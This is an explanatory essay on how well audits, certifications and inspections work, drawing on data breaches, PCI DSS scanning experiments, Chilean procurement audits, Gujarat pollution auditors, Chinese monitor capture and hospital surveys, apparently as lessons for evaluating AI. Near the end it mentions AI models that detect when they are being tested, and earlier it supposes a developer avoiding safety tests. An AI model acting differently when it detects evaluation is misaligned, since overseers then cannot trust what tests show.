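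Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission later found that Lotte Card had been writing national identity numbers into its payment logs without encrypting them. About 450,000 people's numbers leaked, and in March 2026 the commission fined the company 9.62 billion won (The Financial News, *Resident Registration Numbers Stored in Plain Text Logs*, 2026). That July, financial regulators barred Lotte Card from issuing cards to new customers for a month and a half. Money Today (2026) describes this as the first time regulators had suspended a financial company's business over a hack.

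The certificate's criteria covered each stage of handling personal information, so they applied to identity numbers in plain text. The assessors may have missed the numbers or sampled other systems. A certificate can also cover less of a company than customers assume. In its findings on breached telecoms companies, the commission (PIPC) described an ISMS-P certificate that covered some IT services but not the telecommunications network.

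Lotte Card was one of many certified companies to leak data. According to The Asia Business Daily's *Get-Out-of-Fines?*, 27 of the 263 certified companies, about 10 percent, had had data leaks of some size by December 2025, and the authorities had never revoked a certificate. Later that month the government announced that it would start revoking certificates for serious violations, such as leaking the data of more than 10 million people (The Asia Business Daily, *Government*). Lotte Card's leak would not have reached that threshold. In April 2026 the authorities followed with a wider reform, which the law firm Shin & Kim (2026) describes as intended to close the gap between paper compliance and actual security.

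Revocation gives companies a reason to maintain their security after the assessors leave. It can also make certification look more effective than it is. If the authorities had revoked the certificates of all 27 companies, the remaining 236 would have had no leaks, and someone who studied only those would have concluded that certified companies never leak data. A fair count has to include every company that held a certificate at the start of the period, even those that later lost it.

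### Delve and LiteLLM

Assessors did at least carry out assessments at Heartland, Target and Lotte Card. A scandal in 2026 raised the possibility that other companies had been certified with little real assessment. Delve, an American start-up founded in 2023, promised to use AI to cut the work of certification from months to days. In January 2026 one of its founders said the company had more than 1,000 customers, according to Inc.'s *The Delve scandal*. In March an anonymous writer, deepdelver (2026), in *Delve*, accused the company of faking compliance for hundreds of them, by methods that included inventing data and using auditors who approved reports without proper checks. Delve denied the accusations.

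One of Delve's customers was LiteLLM, whose software lets programmers use many AI models through a single interface. That same month, malware got into the open-source version of LiteLLM's product while the company's website was displaying security certificates obtained through Delve. TechCrunch's *Delve did the security compliance on LiteLLM, an AI project hit by malware* (2026) connected the two stories but cautioned against concluding too much from them. One of the certificates, SOC 2, is supposed to cover a company's policies on software dependencies, the outside code its product needs, but malware can still get past a company with good policies and an honest certificate.

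LiteLLM dropped Delve and said it would seek new certificates through a competitor, with an independent auditor of its own choosing, according to TechCrunch's *Popular AI gateway startup LiteLLM ditches controversial startup Delve*. On 21 October 2026, attackers got another compromised version of the software published. LiteLLM's own account, *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026), traces this to a master key that had been in a public code repository since May. The attackers used the key to steal three access tokens for GitHub, the service that hosts the company's code.

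LiteLLM was thus compromised once while Delve's certificates were on its website and again after it left Delve. We can't tell from either incident whether the accusations against Delve are true. An investigator could test them by comparing the evidence in the audit files of randomly selected Delve customers with those customers' actual systems. If the evidence were invented, the failure would be falsification rather than box-ticking.

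### From cases to rates

A thorough investigation can establish how a failure got past an audit. At Heartland, a flaw survived several assessments in a row, and Target ignored a working alarm. Either case alone is enough to show that a certificate doesn't guarantee safety.

Individual cases can't show whether certified companies fail less often than others. Journalists write about certified companies that fail because the contrast makes a good story. They seldom write about certified companies that don't fail, and when an uncertified company fails, there is no certification to question. The invented figures below show how much this matters.

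| Group of 1,000 companies | Breached | Not breached |
|---|---|---|
| Certified | 20 | 980 |
| Uncertified, if certificates go with safety | 60 | 940 |
| Uncertified, if certificates go with danger | 10 | 990 |

The press would carry the same 20 embarrassing stories about certified companies whether their breach rate was a third or twice that of uncertified companies. More stories of this kind would not show whether certified companies are breached less often, and Power's examples of hollow audits had the same problem.

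Short intervals between certification and breach are also less remarkable than they look. If a company renews its certificate every year, a breach on a random date has roughly a one in seven chance of falling within eight weeks of the last assessment, as Target's did. Reporters also have good reason to pick out the shortest intervals.

The Korean figures are more informative than individual cases because they include the 236 certified companies with no reported leak. But there is no matching figure for uncertified companies, so we can't tell whether a leak rate of 10 percent is good or bad. Even with that figure, a simple comparison could mislead. Companies that seek certificates may hold more data and attract more attackers, which would make certification look useless. They may also have been more careful to begin with, which would make certification look effective even if the audit changed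 nothing.

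## Measurements of what certificates and checklists achieve

Researchers can avoid misleading comparisons between certified and uncertified companies by setting up their own business with known faults and applying for a certificate. Rahaman, Wang and Yao (2019), in *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry*, did this with an online shop.

### A shop with 35 planted flaws

The shop had a catalogue, a shopping cart and a checkout, but a dummy payment service and no real customers. The researchers planted 35 flaws related to PCI DSS, then applied to scanning services, which test merchants' websites over the internet. A scanning service could in principle find 29 of the flaws, and the rules required it to withhold a certificate until 26 of those were fixed. It could not detect the other six from outside because they concerned storage, such as keeping card numbers in plain text.

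Scans are important because most merchants never have an on-site audit. Card brands generally require one only for merchants with more than a million transactions a year. Smaller merchants need a quarterly scan and a questionnaire they fill in themselves. The most comprehensive questionnaire for merchants has 340 questions, and a scanner can verify only 31 of the answers.

The researchers tried six commercial services. Each first scanned the shop with every flaw in place. The researchers then repaired only what the service told them to and had it scan again, until the shop passed.

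| Service | Approved by the Council | Price | Flaws found, out of 29 | Flaws left when certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | $2,995 a year | 17 | 18 |
| 2 | Yes | $2,190 a year | 21 | 7 |
| 3 | No | $67 a month | 7 | 25 |
| 4 | Yes | $495 a year | 17 | 18 |
| 5 | Yes | $250 a year | 16 | 15 |
| 6 | No | $59 a quarter | 16 | 20 |

Service 4 uses service 1's scanning equipment, so the two have the same results.

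All six services certified the shop while it still had major flaws. None noticed that the shop accepted login details over an unencrypted connection, and none found either of the two openings for SQL injection, the technique behind the Heartland breach. The services also let through flaws they had found. All six noticed that the shop's database was open to the internet, which should have meant automatic failure, but only services 2 and 5 required a fix.

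Technical difficulty partly explains why the services missed flaws. Each service sent the shop between about 24,000 and 147,000 requests, so they were evidently looking for hidden weaknesses. The researchers also ran four general-purpose website scanners, and only one found an SQL injection flaw. But technical difficulty can't explain why a service would ignore a flaw it had already found. Rahaman and colleagues suggest a commercial motive, since a strict service may lose customers who are tired of failing, but they did not test this explanation. The most expensive service left more than twice as many flaws as the next most expensive, so paying more did not reliably buy a stricter scan.

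Service 2 also reported an SQL injection flaw that did not exist, because it had misread how the shop let customers change currency. The researchers had to rewrite harmless code to get their certificate.

Even so, the scans did some good. The researchers had to fix 21 flaws to pass service 2's scan and three flaws to pass the most lenient service's scan, so even a merchant who wanted only the certificate would have ended up with a safer shop.

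Rahaman and colleagues did not test on-site audits, since they would have needed an audit firm's cooperation to do so. Their results therefore don't show how often assessors miss flaws in the kind of assessment that Heartland and Target passed.

### Flaws in real shops

The same team then scanned 1,203 real websites that took card payments. To avoid disrupting live businesses, they tested for only 17 of the flaws and sent few requests. On 1,031 of the sites, or 86 percent, they found at least one flaw that should have prevented certification, and on 520 they found two or more.

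The researchers assumed that most of these sites had passed a scan, because banks require one, but they did not confirm it. If some banks never check the reports, some of the flawed sites may have had no certificate. The 86 percent also depends heavily on a single flaw. Pages at 760 sites loaded code from elsewhere without checking it for tampering. The researchers rated this as medium severity, because an attacker would first have to prepare a malicious version of the code. Some of the more direct dangers were much rarer, such as accepting unencrypted connections (169 sites) and leaving a database port open to the internet (59 sites).

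Together, the results from the test shop and the real sites are mildly encouraging for scanning. Of the flaws the team looked for on real sites, seven were ones that at least five of the six services had made them repair in the test shop, either directly or as a side effect of another repair. None of the seven appeared on more than 4 percent of real sites, while the unchecked outside code, which only service 2 had caught, appeared on 63 percent. This is what one would expect if merchants repair what scanning services require and leave the rest. Modern software may also prevent some of the seven flaws by default, in which case scanning explains less of their rarity.

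### How long compliance lasts

A scan or an audit describes an organisation on the day of the test. Verizon's *2024 Payment Security Report* gives the results of checks that Verizon made several months before organisations' annual PCI DSS assessments. Nearly all of the organisations had passed an earlier assessment, so the results mostly show whether they had kept their controls working.

| Year | Organisations meeting every requirement | Average share of controls missing |
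|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 55.4% | 5.8% |
| 2019 | 27.9% | 7.7% |
| 2022 | 32.4% | 3.2% |
| 2023 | 14.3% | 4.5% |

Between 2016 and 2023 the share of fully compliant organisations fell by about three quarters, yet the average organisation had fewer controls missing, with more than 95 percent of the required controls in place. An organisation that fails a single test is no longer fully compliant, so a low rate of full compliance doesn't mean that most organisations had abandoned the standard. One missing control can be enough to let an intruder in, but the averages suggest that annual audits keep a good deal of routine security work going.

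The yearly changes are uncertain because the samples seem to be small. Verizon's percentages are consistent with samples of about 34 organisations in 2022 and 63 in 2023, and a sample of 34 has a margin of error of around 16 percentage points either way. Verizon attributes part of the fall in 2023 to the extra work of moving to a new version of the standard. Compliance has also not declined steadily over time. In Verizon's 2013 report, 92.5 percent of organisations failed the interim check, according to Digital Transactions, which is a higher failure rate than in any year in the table.

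Visa's claim that no breached company had been compliant means little, because about two thirds of organisations fail an interim check in an ordinary year.

For log monitoring, however, breached companies did much worse than others. Verizon's 2018 report found that only 8.4 percent of organisations with a confirmed card breach had this requirement in place at the time, according to eWeek. At the interim checks in 2023, 60.3 percent of organisations had it in place. Although the figures come from different years and investigators search harder after a breach, the gap of about 50 points is some evidence that monitoring protects companies.

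Weak enforcement might explain why organisations let their controls lapse. Park and Hastings (2025), in *Weak Enforcement and Low Compliance in PCI DSS*, compared the card standard with HIPAA, the American health data law, and with the EU's GDPR on personal data and NIS2 on cybersecurity. They put compliance at 32 percent for PCI DSS, 92 percent for HIPAA, 87 percent for the GDPR and 70 percent for NIS2, and concluded that stronger enforcement goes with higher compliance.

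These percentages measure different things. The figure for PCI DSS is Verizon's result for 2022. The one for NIS2 is a forecast of how many EU countries would have written the directive into national law by the end of 2025, and has nothing to do with how many companies obey it. For HIPAA and the GDPR, Park and Hastings worked backwards from the number of penalties. In 2022, for example, regulators imposed 493 GDPR penalties in a region with about 36.7 million organisations, which gives

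compliance = 1 − 10,000 × (493 / 36,700,000) ≈ 0.87

The multiplier of 10,000 is arbitrary. A multiplier of 1,000 would make compliance 99 percent, and 100,000 would make it negative. The formula would also give a regulator that never punished anyone a perfect compliance rate. The comparison therefore can't show that companies obey PCI DSS less than they obey the other three.

Park and Hastings are more convincing about how the card industry enforces its standard. The bank that handles a merchant's card payments also monitors the merchant's compliance, and it may hesitate to punish a paying customer. An auditor paid by the company it audits has much the same conflict of interest. Reported fines range from $5,000 to $100,000 a month, which a large retailer could easily afford.

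### What perfect compliance leaves out

An organisation could keep every control in place all year and still be unsafe if the standard itself has gaps. In *Compliance Cautions*, Stevens, Dykstra and colleagues (2020) looked for such gaps in three American standards: version 3.2 of PCI DSS, the tax authority's rules for protecting tax data, and a cybersecurity standard for the electricity grid. Teams of at least three researchers read each standard line by line and asked what could go wrong at an organisation that did only what the text required. They found 148 problems, which they sorted by root cause.

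| Root cause | Problems | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Under-defined process: the text omits steps needed for security | 76 | Power companies did not have to try software updates on a test system before installing them on live equipment |
| Data vulnerability: following the text can expose data | 45 | Staff could restore tax data from a backup without checking whether an attacker had infected it |
| Ambiguous specification: readers can interpret the text differently | 24 | PCI DSS did not say how soon companies must fix weaknesses found in a penetration test |
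| Unenforceable control: nobody can apply the rule as written | 3 | The tax rules required guards and badge checks, which are impractical for staff who work from home |

Four experts who worked with the standards then assessed 49 of the problems. They confirmed 36 from their own experience, judged 10 plausible and rejected 3. These proportions may not hold for the other 99 problems, because the researchers had prioritized the most serious ones. The card industry expert confirmed 18 of 20 problems, but the electricity expert confirmed only 1 of 9 and noted that other standards in the same series help to protect power companies.

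Two New York City officials who assessed the tax rules rejected one problem because their organisation always encrypts whole tax records, although the rules did not require this. Many organisations probably do more than the standards require, so the 148 problems show what the standards permit rather than what usually happens. Stevens and colleagues did not measure how many breaches the problems had caused.

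All four experts had seen auditors use the standards as line-by-line checklists. This supports the researchers' method, which would be unfair if auditors treated the standards as loose guidance. A PCI DSS assessor also told the researchers that companies often put off repairs, then assign one or two people to work on them full time for 30 to 40 days before an inspection. This would help explain why so many organisations fail Verizon's interim checks and then pass their annual assessment.

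Gaps in a standard can last a long time because nobody is responsible for collecting reports of them. Organisations that catalogue software flaws told the researchers that they did not cover standards. The researchers contacted the tax authority nine times in three months and received only automated replies. The PCI Security Standards Council did pass their findings to the group working on the next version of its standard.

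Two clauses in PCI DSS gave companies a reason to avoid wireless scanning and automated monitoring, because companies that used them faced extra checks that they could fail. The researchers rated this as a low risk. The electricity expert said that power companies similarly avoid installing separate equipment to store their logs, partly because it would be one more device they could be fined for.

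### Audits that discouraged auctions in Chile

*Distortion by Audit* (Gerardino, Litschig and Pomeranz, 2023) measured this kind of avoidance in Chile's public purchasing. Public bodies there, such as hospitals and ministries, buy most goods and services through auctions or direct contracts. In an auction, the buyer publishes its criteria in advance and any qualified firm can bid. For a direct contract, an official chooses the supplier and must give a reason for not holding an auction, such as an emergency. The government had been promoting auctions, and the national comptroller, which audits public bodies, assumed that its audits would encourage them too.

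The comptroller tends to audit larger and riskier public bodies, so simply comparing audited bodies with unaudited ones would be misleading. In 2011 and 2012, however, it chose which bodies to audit partly by a secret importance score. Medium-risk bodies just above a cutoff in the score were 16 to 19 percentage points more likely to be audited than those just below it. The bodies did not know about the score, so they could not manipulate it, and those on either side of the cutoff should have been much alike in other ways. If their purchasing differed sharply at the cutoff, the audits were the likely cause.

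Public bodies just above the cutoff had a 7 to 9 percentage point lower share of spending through auctions, and a 6 to 8 point higher share through direct contracts. Officials justified over half of the additional direct contracts as emergencies, a reason that is especially easy to abuse. Auctions with more than three bidders became less common, and suppliers new to a public body won fewer of its contracts. Prices rose by about 10 to 15 percent for the products that the researchers could compare, but these were a small and selected part of all purchases.

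To find out why audits had this effect, the comptroller ran additional audits of 105 contracts in 2015 and recorded every check. Auditors made about 51 checks on the average auction and 19 on the average direct contract. They found about 4.5 faults per auction and 1.8 per direct contract, and were twice as likely to recommend a formal investigation of an auction as of a direct contract. The difference in checks was almost the same after the researchers adjusted for the size and type of purchase. About 90 percent of the difference came from the stage at which officials choose a supplier, where an auction has many more steps. An official who made mistakes at the same rate in every step would therefore look worse for choosing an auction, the more open procedure.

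In a later survey of 213 purchasing officials, 73 percent said the consequences of such faults were at least as bad as a 5 percent pay cut. Fewer than 20 percent thought dismissal, demotion or criminal penalties were very likely, but 66 percent expected a reprimand from their supervisor. Only 27 percent of the officials contacted replied, so the survey may overrepresent people with strong feelings about audits.

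The evidence also counts against two other explanations the researchers considered. One is that officials became careless because they expected no audit the following year, but bodies just above the cutoff were no less likely to have another one. The other is that audits left officials too busy to organise auctions, but the median official reported spending only five hours on an audit.

The direction of the effect is more certain than its size. Being above the cutoff raised the chance of an audit by less than 20 percentage points, so the effect on each audited body must have been several times larger than the difference at the cutoff. Simple scaling gives a fall of 38 to 49 points in the share spent through auctions. Gerardino and colleagues consider that estimate large and too imprecise to rely on. The effect had also roughly halved by the second year, perhaps because other public bodies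 had their own audits or heard what auditors looked for.

Direct contracts can be a reasonable alternative to auctions. Other research has found that officials with more discretion sometimes get better prices and quality, and an auction makes little sense in a real emergency. But a change in what public bodies needed is unlikely to explain the sudden rise in emergencies after audits, since their total spending and mix of products stayed much the same.

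This is goal displacement, but it differs from the drift in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, where people do more of the work that an auditor measures because they are rewarded for it. The Chilean auditors gave no credit for choosing an auction and recorded only the faults in it, so officials held fewer auctions. An AI developer could face the same incentive if auditors criticised the details of the safety tests it published but said little about tests it never ran.

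Gerardino and colleagues suggest that auditors could check the same number of steps in each procedure, look harder at the reasons for direct contracts, or treat minor mistakes in auctions more leniently. Checking fewer steps in each auction would make auctions less risky for officials, but auditors would miss some real faults.

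## Field studies of who pays the auditor and whether visits are announced

Chile's auditors worked for the state, so they had no clients to lose. An auditor whom the audited company picks and pays has a reason to be lenient. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested how much this matters in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Working with the state's pollution regulator, they changed how auditors were picked and paid for about half of the audited factories in two regions and left the rest unchanged.

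### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

Under a 1996 court order, factories in Gujarat with a high potential for pollution must submit an environmental audit every year. The auditor spends about a day at the plant in each of three seasons, measures pollutants in its wastewater and chimney gases, and reports to the plant and the regulator. As safeguards, the rules already limited an audit firm to three years in a row at the same plant and allowed the regulator to strike off an auditor who filed false reports.

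But plants chose their own auditors and bargained over the price. They reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) on average. The researchers estimated that taking all the measurements at a typical textile plant, the most common kind in the sample, cost about 40,000 rupees. With fees that low, many auditors were probably reporting measurements they had never made.

The trial covered 473 plants and ran through 2009 and 2010. The researchers randomly put 233 plants under a new system with four parts:

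- They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept the choice.
- They paid the auditor from a central pool, at a flat rate of 45,000 rupees.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20 percent of the auditors' plant readings, typically about ten days after the audit. Everyone knew the odds of such a back-check, but the visits themselves came without warning.
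- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely they matched the back-checks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the trial, the colleges also back-checked a sample of plants under the old system, where auditors did not expect it. The results for airborne particles were especially bad. Auditors reported 73 percent of these plants at between 75 and 100 percent of the legal limit, which is compliant but not suspiciously clean. The back-checks placed only 19 percent in that range. They found 59 percent of plants over the limit, against 7 percent in the auditors' reports. Some plants were much cleaner than their auditors had reported, which suggests that auditors were inventing numbers rather than adjusting real ones.

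The figures below combine all the air and water pollutants.

| Plants | Readings within the limit, according to auditors | Readings within the limit, according to back-checks | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old system | 85% | 56% | 29 points |
| New system | 67% | 62% | 5 points |

Under the old system, about 29 percent of audit readings falsely showed compliance. The new system cut that share by about 80 percent. Even under the new system, auditors reported 39 percent of plants as just below the limit for airborne particles, compared with 14 percent in the back-checks.

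Most of the gap must have come from the auditors, rather than from plants running their filters on the day of the audit and switching them off afterwards. Plants under both systems knew the date in advance, and those under the new system had more reason to clean up for the day because their auditors were more likely to report what they found. Yet the gap was far smaller under the new system.

The new system might also have attracted more honest auditors. Duflo and colleagues could check this because some audit firms worked under both systems at once, nine in the first year and 15 in the second. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a compliant reading at a plant under the new system than at one under the old, so the auditors evidently already knew how to measure pollution.

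### Did the plants get cleaner?

About six months after the last audit, the researchers measured pollution at the plants in both groups and found it was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system. A standard deviation measures how much readings vary, and these varied a great deal. For the organic waste that uses up oxygen in rivers, the difference is about 43 milligrams per litre, against an average of 191 and a legal limit of 30.

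Almost all of the improvement was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than 3 percentage points, which could easily be chance. The regulator's enforcement probably explains this pattern, because a plant slightly over the limit had little to fear from an honest auditor. When the regulator's own inspectors found a plant at up to one and a half times the limit, the regulator threatened closure or cut off the utilities in less than 10 percent of cases. It did so in more than 70 percent of cases when a plant was above ten times the limit.

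The estimated fall in pollution also depends partly on a few very dirty plants in the comparison group. When the researchers capped the highest 1 percent of readings, the estimate dropped from 0.21 to 0.11 standard deviations. They argue against capping because those plants had long records of violations and their other readings were high too. The evidence that auditors became more honest is much stronger than the evidence about how much cleaner the plants became.

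### Four changes at once

Every plant under the new system got all four changes at once, so the trial can't show which of them caused the effect. Testing every combination would have meant splitting the plants into 16 groups of only about 30 each.

The parts of the package also seem to depend on one another. Auditors who were paid more but faced no back-checks could pocket the extra money or pass some of it to the plant. If plants still chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would bring in business even with some risk of a back-check. An auditor whom the regulator assigns but underpays can't afford to take the samples. Someone who copies only the cheapest part of the package therefore has little reason to expect the same result.

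Two findings hint that the accuracy bonuses and the back-checks each had a separate effect. Under the new system only, pollution readings in the audits jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when the accuracy bonuses began. Auditors also became more accurate at old-system plants after a recent back-check at one, presumably because they realised it could happen again. Neither comparison was randomised, so something else may have changed at the same time.

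The reform cost about $1,300 per plant. Duflo and colleagues put the benefits at about $7,300, but call the figures tentative, partly because they had to borrow their estimates of pollution's harm. They also point out that two years may be too short to judge the reform, since auditors might eventually start to collude with the people who check them.

### Paying the monitor another way

China tried something similar on a much larger scale, and the results were worse. City leaders there are judged partly on air quality, and some local officials had sprayed water near the sensors to lower the readings. In 2016 the central government transferred nearly 1,500 monitoring stations from the cities to six private companies. It chose the companies by tender, paid them itself and spread each one's stations over several provinces to discourage close ties with local officials.

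*Strategic Capture of Monitors* (Fisman, Wang and Ye, 2026) examines whether cities gave other business to the companies that ran their monitoring stations. The rules allowed this, and the six companies were major suppliers of environmental monitoring equipment. After the reform, the chance that a city had bought something else from its station operator rose by 16.6 percentage points, from a base of 12.5 percent. Once a city signed such a contract, its stations' pollution readings fell, but satellite measurements did not change. Officials also took less action against polluting firms within 15 kilometres of a station.

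Innocent purchases from a company whose engineers were already in town would not explain why reported pollution fell, or why contracts increased only in cities whose leaders were still young enough for promotion. Fisman and colleagues estimate that in the cities that signed such contracts, collusion cancelled between 65 and 130 percent of any improvement the reform had brought. At the upper end of that range, the air in those cities would have been cleaner without the reform.

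The central government paid the companies' fees, but their future profits still depended partly on the cities. Trustwave reportedly had a similar conflict, since it hoped to sell other services to its audit clients. A rule that only stops a company from paying for its audit does not remove this conflict. An obvious further step is to bar auditors from selling anything else to the organisations they audit. Fisman and colleagues suspect that China did not do this because it might have discouraged companies from bidding for the monitoring work.

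### Hospitals before and during an inspection

The Gujarat plants knew the dates of their audits, and only the back-checks were unannounced. Most of the research on whether the main visit should be unannounced comes from hospitals. Accreditation surveyors check hospitals against a set of standards, usually every few years, and a hospital that knows the date can prepare.

Devkaran and O'Farrell (2015), in *The impact of hospital accreditation on quality measures*, followed a 150-bed hospital in Abu Dhabi for four years around its accreditation survey in December 2009. They used about 12,000 patient records to track 27 measures, such as how often staff completed consent forms or reassessed patients' pain. In the year before the survey, 20 of the measures were rising, 13 of them by a statistically significant amount. Afterwards, seven dropped significantly and only two improved.

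The evidence that compliance rose before the survey is stronger than the evidence that it fell afterwards. Devkaran and O'Farrell fitted straight lines to the data, and some of them reach impossible values. The line for anaesthesia consent forms starts at 55 percent and climbs 5 points a month, which would put it at about 115 percent by the time of the survey. The estimated 15-point drop then only brings it back to 100. Average compliance did dip after the surveyors left, but it settled at around 90 percent, some 20 points above where it had started. Preparing for the survey therefore seems to have produced a lasting improvement at this hospital, although without a comparison hospital it is hard to be sure the survey was the cause.

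The Joint Commission, the main hospital accreditation body in the United States, has made its visits unannounced since 2006, which lets researchers test whether patients fare differently while surveyors are in the building. *Patient mortality during unannounced accreditation surveys at US hospitals* (Barnett, Olenski and Jena, 2017) compared patients admitted to 1,984 hospitals during survey weeks with those admitted in the three weeks before and after. All were on Medicare, the public insurance programme that mainly covers older people. The two groups of patients were much alike, as expected, because hospitals could not choose the survey week.

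Of the patients admitted in survey weeks, 7.03 percent died within 30 days, compared with 7.21 percent in other weeks. Adjusting for differences between the patients narrowed the gap to 0.12 percentage points, with a margin of error from 0.01 to 0.22. Over the roughly 245,000 admissions in survey weeks, that small gap amounts to about 290 fewer deaths, with a range of about 25 to 540. At major teaching hospitals, the adjusted gap was three times as large.

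It isn't clear what the staff did differently. Surveyors look for things such as good hygiene, but neither infection rates nor the other safety measures changed significantly. In Miller's *Under Scrutiny*, an account published by Harvard Medical School, the researchers suggest that doctors and nurses were more alert because someone was watching. The effect faded soon after the surveyors left.

If the extra care lasts only about a week, accreditation may make little difference to patients over a year. *Association between patient outcomes and accreditation in US hospitals* (Lam, Figueroa and Feyman, 2018) found no difference in surgical deaths or readmissions between accredited and unaccredited hospitals. But hospitals choose whether to seek accreditation, so this comparison has the same weakness as comparing certified companies with uncertified ones.

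### The Danish trial

*Unannounced versus Announced Hospital Surveys* (Ehlers, Simonsen and colleagues, 2017) reports a randomised trial comparing unannounced with announced inspections at 23 of Denmark's 30 public hospitals. Neither the Abu Dhabi study nor the American one made this comparison. Every hospital received a date for a meeting at which surveyors would present their findings, and was led to expect the inspection in the two days before it. The surveyors came when expected at 11 hospitals and about three months early at the other 12.

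The surveyors checked 113 indicators in each department they visited, for about 16,000 measurements in all. They found faults in 4.0 percent of the measurements on unannounced visits and 3.5 percent on announced ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The researchers had expected 10 percent and 5 percent.

The trial ruled out an effect as large as the researchers had expected, but a smaller, useful effect is still possible. Within the margin of error, unannounced visits could find up to 2.5 percentage points more faults, an increase of about 70 percent from the starting figure of 3.5 percent. They could also find somewhat fewer.

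The bigger problem is that the hospitals knew the findings would stay private and would not affect their accreditation. Many Danish doctors already complained that preparing for surveys took time away from patients, so managers who knew the survey date may have decided not to prepare. Ehlers and colleagues raise this possibility but found no proof of it. They also cite an Australian pilot in which short-notice surveys suggested that more organisations would fail than had failed their previous survey.

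### How all three findings can be true

Suppose a hospital has 100 faults on an ordinary day. If it knows when the surveyors are coming, it clears up 40 of them. Staff fix or hide another 10 once the surveyors arrive, whether or not the visit was announced. An announced visit can then find at most 50 faults and an unannounced visit 90, a difference equal to the 40 faults the hospital would have cleared up in advance.

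The Abu Dhabi hospital wanted its accreditation and prepared for months before the visit, so that number was probably large. The Danish hospitals had no formal reason to prepare. If they did nothing, the number was zero, and announced and unannounced visits would find the same 90 faults. The American study concerns the other 10. Staff behaved differently after the surveyors arrived, which they can do with or without warning.

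Some of the 40 faults may also stay fixed. If the hospital trains its nurses properly for an announced survey, patients benefit long after the surveyors have gone, as seems to have happened in Abu Dhabi. An unannounced visit gives a more accurate picture of an ordinary day, but it gives the hospital no deadline to work towards.

The Danish trial could not measure whether a permanent system of unannounced visits keeps hospitals ready all year, which is the main way such a system is supposed to work. Its surprise visits were a one-off, and the hospitals had no idea they might happen. The United States has had a permanent system for years, and the drop in deaths during survey weeks suggests that its hospitals still do not work at their best the rest of the time.

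One reason may be that the hospitals have little to fear. Barnett told Fox News that more than 98 percent of them passed (*When hospital inspectors are in town, fewer patients die, study says*). Lazear's result is that a check at an unknown time changes behaviour only if the expected penalty is high enough. Losing accreditation would be a severe penalty for a hospital, but it hardly ever happens.

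### Clean air one day in six

Many of the monitors that measure fine-particle air pollution in the United States run only one day in six, because a site costs about $21,000 a year on that schedule and $41,000 if it runs daily. The Environmental Protection Agency publishes the whole timetable a year ahead. A county whose readings are too high faces stricter rules for its factories and can lose federal money for roads.

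Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used satellite images from 2001 to 2013 to measure air quality on the five days out of six when these monitors were off. Particle pollution around the monitors was 1.6 percent lower on the days they ran. Nothing else in the economy or the weather follows a six-day cycle, so the schedule is the likely cause. There was no such gap around monitors that ran every day, and the gap disappeared when a monitor was retired.

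The gap in pollution between monitored and unmonitored days was more than 7 percent when a county's recent readings had come close to the legal limit, and almost zero when its air had been good. People seem to have cut pollution on monitored days only when it was worth the trouble. A gap of 1.6 percent makes the recorded average about 1.3 percent too low, while a gap of 7 percent makes it about 6 percent too low. The records are therefore least accurate for counties near the legal limit, where accuracy matters most.

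Local governments may have helped to organise this. On days when the monitors were running, cities were 10 percent more likely to issue a public warning asking residents to drive less and avoid other polluting activities. High pollution can't explain the extra warnings, since the air was cleaner on those days.

A random timetable would make this much harder, but the agency chose a fixed cycle because it was cheaper to administer. Daily monitoring also removes the problem. *Informed Enforcement*, a study of China's monitors in the period before the central government handed them to private companies, found that real-time measurement led officials to take more action against local polluters and reduced pollution overall.

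The reliability of continuous measurement still depends on who controls the instrument, as China's later experience shows. In *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021) tested more than 1,300 American pollution monitors for signs that someone was shutting them down at convenient moments, and found clusters of suspicious monitors in 14 metropolitan areas.

### What surprise can and cannot do

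Unannounced visits prevent temporary preparations that take time to arrange. Scanlan, Flenady and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Impact of Short-Notice Accreditation Assessment on Hospitals' Patient Safety*, list some of the ways hospitals game an announced visit. Hospitals put their most compliant staff on duty, plan the timetable so that surveyors miss the worst areas, distract the surveyors, and make friends with them. The first two tactics mostly need advance warning, but hospitals can still use the others during a surprise visit.

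Since July 2023, Australia has required hospitals to accept assessments at short notice, which can mean about 48 hours. That is enough time to change a duty roster or tidy a storeroom, but not to retrain a department or make up for months of missed safety checks without falsifying records. Whether two days' warning is acceptable depends on which faults the assessor most wants to find.

Unannounced visits also do little for an assessor who relies on what people say. Due, Thorsen and Kousgaard (2021), in *The survey visit as a key evaluative event in accreditation*, studied inspections of Danish family doctors, who had a year's notice. The surveyors read the clinics' documents, looked around and asked questions, and the accreditation body told them to believe the answers unless they had reason not to. Most of the doctors and staff interviewed had tried to be honest. The few who misled the surveyors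 did so over rules they thought excessive, and the surveyors had trouble noticing. All but ten of the 1,606 clinics were accredited. Arriving unannounced would not have helped the surveyors tell true answers from false ones, but repeating a measurement, as the engineering colleges did in Gujarat, might have.

A surprise visit also can't show how people behave when nobody is watching, because staff soon learn that the inspectors have arrived. American hospitals even train staff in "survey readiness", according to AcademyHealth, a health research organisation. Only a check that people don't recognise as a check avoids this problem, which also arises with AI models that detect when they are being tested.

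Finding more faults may not make anyone safer either. In a second trial in Gujarat, the researchers' project hired recently retired regulator staff to inspect a randomly chosen half of the plants more often. *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), a report for the project's funder, gives preliminary results. Inspections rose from about two a year to four, and the regulator cited more plants for violations and threatened more with closure. Pollution fell by about 0.1 standard deviations, too little to distinguish from chance. The researchers attribute this to the several steps between an inspection and a penalty, which let a plant collect citations for a long time before it is punished.

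The estimates of 0.21 and 0.1 from the two Gujarat trials are both uncertain enough that the true effects could be the same, so the trials don't show that better auditors work and more inspections don't. In the second trial, the number of citations went up while the plants stayed about as dirty as before, so counting violations can be a misleading measure of success.

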